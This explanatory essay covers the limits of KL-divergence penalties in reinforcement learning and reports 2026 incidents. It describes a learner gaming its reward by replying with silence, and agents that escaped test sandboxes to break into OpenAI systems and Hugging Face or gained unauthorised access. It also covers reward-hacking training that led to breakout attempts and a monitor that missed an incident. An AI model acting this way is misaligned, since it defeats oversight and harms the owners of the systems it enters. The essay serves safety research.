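Suppose a doctor would never prescribe a certain lethal dose, and an imitator learns from a million of the doctor's prescriptions. None of them contains that dose, but the imitator can't rule out that the next one will. Laplace's rule of succession, a common way to estimate such probabilities, assigns 1/(n + 2) to an event that has not occurred in n trials, which here is about one in a million. This is an excellent imitation, since the divergence of the doctor's policy from the imitator's is only a millionth of a nat.

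Now suppose a flawed reward favours the lethal dose, and reinforcement learning raises its probability to one half. The divergence from the imitator is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.000001) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.999999) = 6.56 − 0.35 ≈ 6.2 nats.

The divergence from the doctor is infinite because the doctor's probability is zero. Staying close to the imitator therefore does not guarantee staying close to the doctor. More data helps very little. With data on a billion prescriptions, the imitator's probability falls to one in a billion, but a policy that raises it to one half still diverges from the imitator by only 9.7 nats.

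A developer could respond by setting a budget below 6.2 nats. But the budget has to cover everything the model does differently from the baseline, including the improvements that training is meant to produce. If an answer has 1,000 tokens and useful changes use 0.01 nats per token, they total 10 nats, which already exceeds the budget.

Cohen and colleagues proved a more general result about an idealised imitator, which considers every computer program that could have produced the demonstrations and gives shorter programs more weight. Any program that describes the demonstrator can be given an exception that makes it switch to maximising reward after some event that has never happened before. The data fit both versions equally well, so the imitator must give the modified program some weight, reduced only by a factor of 2 for each extra bit. If the exception takes 100 bits to write, an agent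 that follows the modified program has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most 69 nats over its whole lifetime, however long that is and however well the demonstrators behaved.

The agent only has to wait for an event that is both new and simple to describe. As the training data grows, the simplest events stop being new, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows extremely slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous training datasets.

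### The silent teacher

To test the argument on a real model, Cohen and colleagues had a learner play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral played the student and also served as the baseline. Another program scored how positive the student's replies were, and the learner received a higher reward for more positive replies. The learner had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation instead of a fixed penalty.

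With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, the baseline predicted more silence, so staying silent used very little more. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the conversation. With 10 nats, it moved in the same direction with moderate success.

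Another language model, used to compare pairs of conversations, rated the original baseline better than the 10-nat teacher 85 per cent of the time and better than the 20-nat teacher 89 per cent of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were at least as common as in shorter ones, although the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor the total divergence instead of the per-token average.

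A budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the baseline does in only one of about 22,000 (e¹⁰) conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the baseline probably overestimated how often people do this.

Cohen and colleagues' experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the learner had earned too little reward. The behaviour the learner produced, silence, is also not catastrophic. They acknowledge that their theorem concerns an imitator nobody can build, and that the experiment did not confirm one step in the argument, that policies with nearly the highest reward tend to be simple. The experiment does confirm that a learner can use a modest budget to push a real model into behaviour its demonstrators would hardly ever show.

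The proposed remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible account of the demonstrator gives it. Suppose the demonstrator turns left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1 under one plausible account, and left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4 under another. The imitator then turns left with probability 0.6, turns right with probability 0.1, and asks for help the remaining 30 per cent of the time. As long as the true account is among the plausible ones, the imitator gives zero probability to any action the demonstrator never takes, and no finite budget can raise that probability.

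This restores the backup role that ordinary language-model training leaves out, and gives it to a person. Requests for help become rarer over time. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator, even approximately, for a large language model, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend a rough substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic. They also accept that the imitator might limit what a very capable system can do.

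### Measuring distance over visited states

*Correlated Proxies* (2024), which came out a few months before Cohen and colleagues' paper, instead measures the distance between two policies by comparing how often they visit each state and take each action there.

Suppose a baseline driver turns right at a fork 1 per cent of the time, and a new policy always does. Both then keep to their lane in the same way for 1,000 steps. Their actions differ only at the fork, where the divergence is ln 100 = 4.6 nats, or 0.0046 nats per step on average. But the new policy spends all its time on a road where the baseline spends 1 per cent of its time, so the divergence between the states they visit is 4.6 nats. A single decision with lasting consequences therefore affects the divergence between visited states much more than the per-step average.

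The paper also uses the chi-squared divergence, χ² = Σ (π(a) − β(a))²/β(a), which penalises large increases in rare behaviour far more heavily than the KL divergence does. Raising the probability of the lethal dose from one in a million to one half gives a chi-squared divergence of about 250,000 and a KL divergence of 6.2 nats. If the dose is a thousand times rarer under the baseline, the chi-squared divergence is a thousand times higher, while the KL divergence rises only to 9.7 nats.

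The main theoretical result concerns a proxy, a reward that only approximates what the designer wants. Scale the proxy and the true reward so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the baseline, and let r be the correlation between them there. If a new policy raises the average proxy reward by G, the true reward changes by at least

r·G − √((1 − r²)·χ²).

The second term covers the part of the true reward that the proxy misses. With r = 0.8, a gain of G = 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. With χ² = 4, the bound is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the true reward may have fallen.

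This answers part of Cohen and colleagues' criticism. A limit of χ² = 1 would keep the probability of prescribing the lethal dose at or below about one in 1,000, compared with one in two for a KL budget of 6.2 nats. One in 1,000 is still a thousand times the imitator's rate, and the doctor never prescribes that dose. The guarantee also concerns average reward, so it protects better against gradual losses than against single disasters. Measuring states adds little in a plain text conversation, because the state is the whole text and already records every earlier action. It matters more for agents, whose actions change files, accounts and other people's systems.

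### What agents did in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their closed environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of this to an internal research model that ran with reduced safeguards, and states that no human directed it.

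Anthropic has reported four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In a later assessment, Anthropic explains that the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. It found that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

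These were tests, so the models weren't learning from the actions that did the damage. But OpenAI found that similar behaviour had become more common during an earlier training run that contributed to the research model. That training reinforced agents' searches for hidden files and their attempts to test the limits of their environment. OpenAI thinks this reinforcement may have contributed to what happened in July.

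Tasks without a known solution played a large part in the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the main test (22 per cent), yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. If every permitted approach fails, a persistent agent tries approaches that are less likely under its policy and further from what its designers expected. In a July post on another model, OpenAI reports that earlier models stopped at such limits, while the new one often kept trying.

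Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model the company trained on 80 real training environments in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulated tests, this model tried to break out of its environment and attacked simulated outside systems. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave as much. The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that rewarding cheating can lead to harmful exploration elsewhere, although the tests were simulations and Anthropic was examining its own models.

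A model's behavior depends on the state it is in as well as on its training. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise systems in the same kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A policy's safety in everyday use may therefore be a poor predictor of how it acts in an unusual test. Neither company attributes the incidents to a weak divergence penalty, so they do not test Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

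### Pauses and closed environments

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some stayed closed until staff could review them. OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model gained limited internet access, its second halt in three months according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

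By then, OpenAI had removed live internet access from the training of its most advanced models. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), it describes an "offline world" of saved web pages in which agents can still learn to search and use applications. This is the same solution as practising helicopter flight in a simulator. It limits the damage the agents' mistakes can do, but does not make the exploration itself safer. It works only while the agents cannot get out of the offline environment, and the agents that OpenAI set to attack its own defences still found new weaknesses to repair.

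The companies also added monitors, which resemble the switch in a Simplex system, so the timing of the handover matters here too. OpenAI aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If the alarm is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is false before they are expected to pause the activity. An agent that acts every ten seconds can take 360 actions in that hour. That response time would have been fast enough in July, since OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's new monitor for tests blocks a suspicious action before it runs, then ends the task.

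Monitors can fail in the same unfamiliar states as the agent. In Anthropic's assessment, one type of monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning afterward, would have missed the most worrying incident because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

### Teaching agents when to stop

An agent can often stop safely by declining a task or asking a question, but it will rarely do so if only completed tasks earn a reward. OpenAI is therefore expanding the use of scoring programs that also reward an agent for recognising a broken task or stopping safely.

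In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) built a similar choice into the agent's policy. The agent makes a plan, checks whether it is safe, and then acts or refuses. Training compares two complete attempts at a task and favours the better one, which captures differences in safety that a single score often misses. On three small language models, the method reduced harmful behaviour by up to 50 per cent while preserving or improving performance on harmless tasks. The tests covered harmful requests, hidden malicious instructions and leaks of private data.

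An agent also needs to know which actions it can't undo. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied this question for language-model agents by testing finished models, and studies it during training instead. A widely used standard for connecting agents to tools lets a tool's supplier label it as read-only or destructive, but the labels are only advisory. Other systems restrict the agent from outside the model, either by granting each action only the permissions it needs or by blocking actions that would be hard to reverse. Blocking those actions lets the agent explore the reversible ones freely, without knowing in advance which of the others are safe.
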